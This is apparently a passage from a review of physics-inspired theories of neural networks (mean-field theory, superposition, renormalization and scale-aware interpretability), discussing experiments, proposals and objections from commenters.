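Another difficulty is that language models seem to represent more features than they have neurons, which researchers call superposition. Each feature is then a direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, two random directions overlap by about 0.03. If 50 other features are active, together they interfere with a given feature by about 0.03 × √50 ≈ 0.2, compared with 1 for the feature itself. A sum of many small overlaps is nearly Gaussian, so a field theory might treat it as noise. But the limit of infinite width with a fixed number of examples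 assumes far more neurons than features, which is not true of a layer with superposition.

The data in these theories are also much simpler than real data. The solved cases mostly use Gaussian inputs, points on a sphere or random bits. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model has to follow topic and tone over long stretches of text while also tracking grammar and the meanings of single words. A theory with independent inputs has no counterpart to this hierarchy.

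Tests on transformers have covered only a small part of the theory: whether learning rates transfer, how closely language models of different widths agree, and how much data attention needs in simplified models. None of them tests a prediction about which mechanism a language model will learn. Dmitry and Lauren expect mean-field theory to work best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones.

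### Trained networks as collections of mechanisms

Vaintrob, Greenspan and their colleagues propose that field theory could help interpretability researchers work out how a trained network produces its answers. In their picture, a large network consists of many fairly simple mechanisms that share its neurons. Some of these mechanisms behave almost like a Gaussian process, while others have to be described with mean-field theory.

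On this view it makes no sense to ask whether a real network is in the kernel regime or the mean-field regime, because the theorems describe infinitely wide networks and no real network is wide enough for them to apply. Individual mechanisms can still resemble one regime or the other. The mechanism for recognizing MNIST digits looks Gaussian, and the one for modular addition looks like mean-field theory. Mechanisms also compete for a limited amount of weight. One conjecture is that this competition affects each mechanism like stronger weight decay, which could push a network with standard scaling toward mean-field behaviour.

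The theorem of Vaintrob and Hänni gives the proposal some support. For any function a small network can learn, some infinitely wide network makes nearly the same predictions, so a search among mean-field solutions leaves out nothing essential, at least for a fixed number of layers. However, two networks can make the same predictions in different ways, so the theorem does not show that a particular trained network uses the mechanism the mean-field equations describe.

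Modular addition is the best example of theory matching trained networks, because mean-field theory predicts the wave-like weights they learn. Rubin and colleagues did not train networks to test this calculation, so Dmitry and Lauren overstate the evidence when they call it a complete explanation, verified by experiment to extremely high precision.

*Renormalization Redux* suggests a modest first step in the discussion that followed it. Researchers usually test an explanation of part of a network by replacing that part with the explanation and measuring how much performance drops. They could also model the difference between the part and its explanation as nearly Gaussian noise. A good fit would mean that the difference contains no structure beyond correlations, while a poor fit would mean that the explanation has missed something.

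### Training each neuron alone

Dmitry and Lauren tested the idea behind mean-field theory in a network with two inputs, one wide hidden layer and a bounded activation, trained on unlimited data. Each neuron has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. After training, the points formed a clover-leaf shape, whereas a Gaussian process would have left them in a round cloud.

They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons from random weights. Each new neuron learned the task in combination with the background, without interacting with the other new neurons. Plotted together, the new neurons formed the same clover leaf. When combined into a network, they had a loss very similar to the original's.

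This is the self-consistency condition of the adaptive-kernel theory, implemented by training instead of by solving equations. The result holds only if the background is one that its own neurons would reproduce. In a control experiment where the background was a network closer to a Gaussian process, the separately trained neurons did not align with it.

The experiment is a clear demonstration but a weak test of the larger proposal. Dmitry and Lauren compared the clouds by eye and gave no figures for the losses. With one hidden layer, a neuron's response depends only on its own weights and the remaining error. In a deeper network, its input also comes from neurons that are changing, so the layers must also be consistent with one another.

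### Interpretability at a chosen scale

Greenspan and colleagues want to go further and give guarantees about what an explanation leaves out. Their agenda, scale-aware interpretability, borrows from the renormalization group, a physics method for describing a system at different scales. They distinguish implicit renormalization, which is any coarsening a network learns for itself, from explicit renormalization, a tool that researchers apply afterwards to produce a simplified description.

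Diffusion image generators are their clearest example of the implicit kind. These models start from noise and remove it in steps, settling the overall composition before the textures, so the noise level acts as a scale. For the explicit kind, they point to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. When researchers allow more features, a coarse one such as "scientist" can split into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

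Greenspan and colleagues want to be able to choose a behaviour to protect and an acceptable error, find a reduced set of features that describes the network, and show that no change confined to the discarded details can alter the behaviour by more than that error. Current tools offer nothing close to this guarantee. Physicists can prove such a separation of scales for some systems, and the researchers hope to do so first in toy models.

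Ranking features by variance, the usual method, would not be enough because it can miss rare but important ones. Suppose a feature is active on one input in a million, with a strength of 10. It contributes 10² × 10⁻⁶ = 0.0001 to the variance, so a method that drops every direction with variance below 0.001 would discard it, even if it triggers a dangerous action. Greenspan and colleagues list a related failure, in which a feature shrinks as the description gets coarser but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. The Alignment Research Center's work on cumulants is aimed at the same kind of rare event.

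The agenda is still a plan to build a toy model in which researchers know the true hierarchy of features, and then a general tool for real networks that would improve on sparse autoencoders. Greenspan and colleagues accept that the tool may require too much compute for the largest models, and that guarantees proved in ideal cases may weaken in practice.

### Objections and replies

Simon and colleagues defend a broader programme, learning mechanics, which uses the equations of training to try to predict aggregate quantities such as the loss and the average behaviour of hidden layers. As evidence for it, they cite solvable models, infinite-width limits, simple empirical laws, theories of how to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and regularities that recur across different networks. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology, and they expect each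 to help the other.

*Quick Paper Review*, a critical reading of their paper, finds this too optimistic. It accepts that there will be some theory but doubts that it will be useful or broad. The one clear practical success is the μP rule for learning rates, which engineers could have found by experiment or with a toy model. The reviewer also objects that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm inside a particular network, so it could not be used to audit one.

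Simon and colleagues reply to such critics that deep learning has succeeded only recently, and that little effort has gone into its theory compared with other sciences. They add that a theory of parts of a system can be valuable without explaining the whole. These are reasons for patience, but the applications are still missing. The reviewer points out that simple toy models of superposition used far less mathematics and led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading laboratory uses in production. The reviewer later became slightly more favourable, mainly because the mean-field work had made predictions that experiments confirmed.

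One commenter on the review argued instead that sophisticated theory's trouble extending to the largest models shows that a theory of data is missing. The reviewer replied that researchers knew by 2016 that networks can fit completely random labels, so any account of how networks generalize must refer to the task. But generalization also depends on the network and its training, which a theory of data alone would leave out.

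The proposal to use renormalization faces a more technical objection. A field theorist commenting on *Renormalization Redux* pointed out that physicists must first choose a cutoff, a limit beyond which they ignore the details, and be able to justify it. In a crystal, the spacing of the atoms provides one. The reply named the ratio of depth to width and a scale in the data as candidates, but acknowledged that how the two fit together was not yet known. The 2026 agenda also leaves the matter open. It treats the right scale as something to discover, probably a combination of several quantities that researchers can now measure.

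Another commenter doubted that anything inside a network can show which details are noise. A language model may wander off the subject and come back, and researchers can't tell from its predictions whether the detour mattered. The agenda partly answers this by requiring researchers to name the behaviour they care about before they simplify anything. The difficulty is then choosing the behaviour, which is hard when nobody has thought of the danger.

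The last objection is that neurons may differ too much from one another for statistical physics, which works well on systems whose parts are much alike, such as the molecules of a gas. A third commenter imagined applying it to a tiger, given only chemical measurements from every point in its body. The method might recover the tiger's overall thermodynamics, but it is unclear whether it could find the organs.

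The authors replied that they do not want to assume that all the parts are alike, and suggested treating a network the way physicists treat a semiconductor. Physicists describe the regular crystal with one theory, treat the few impurities near the point of interest individually, and average over the distant ones. In a network, the nearby impurities would be the specific circuits behind a given answer, and the crystal would be everything else. So far this is an analogy, and the experiment with separately trained neurons did not test it because all of those neurons belonged to the same mechanism.
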